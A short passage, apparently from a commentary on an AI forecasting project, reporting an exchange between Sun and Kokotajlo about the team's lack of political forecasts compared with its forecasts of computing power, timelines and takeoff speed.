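Politics, like openness, received little attention. Sun pointed out to Kokotajlo that the team had published detailed forecasts of computing power, timelines and takeoff speed but nothing similar on politics, although much of the plot depends on political decisions. Kokotajlo agreed that politics was hard to predict. A general preference for measurable trends explains both gaps better than a particular blind spot about open models, since politicians have little to do with open-source software or with how OpenAI sees its competitors.
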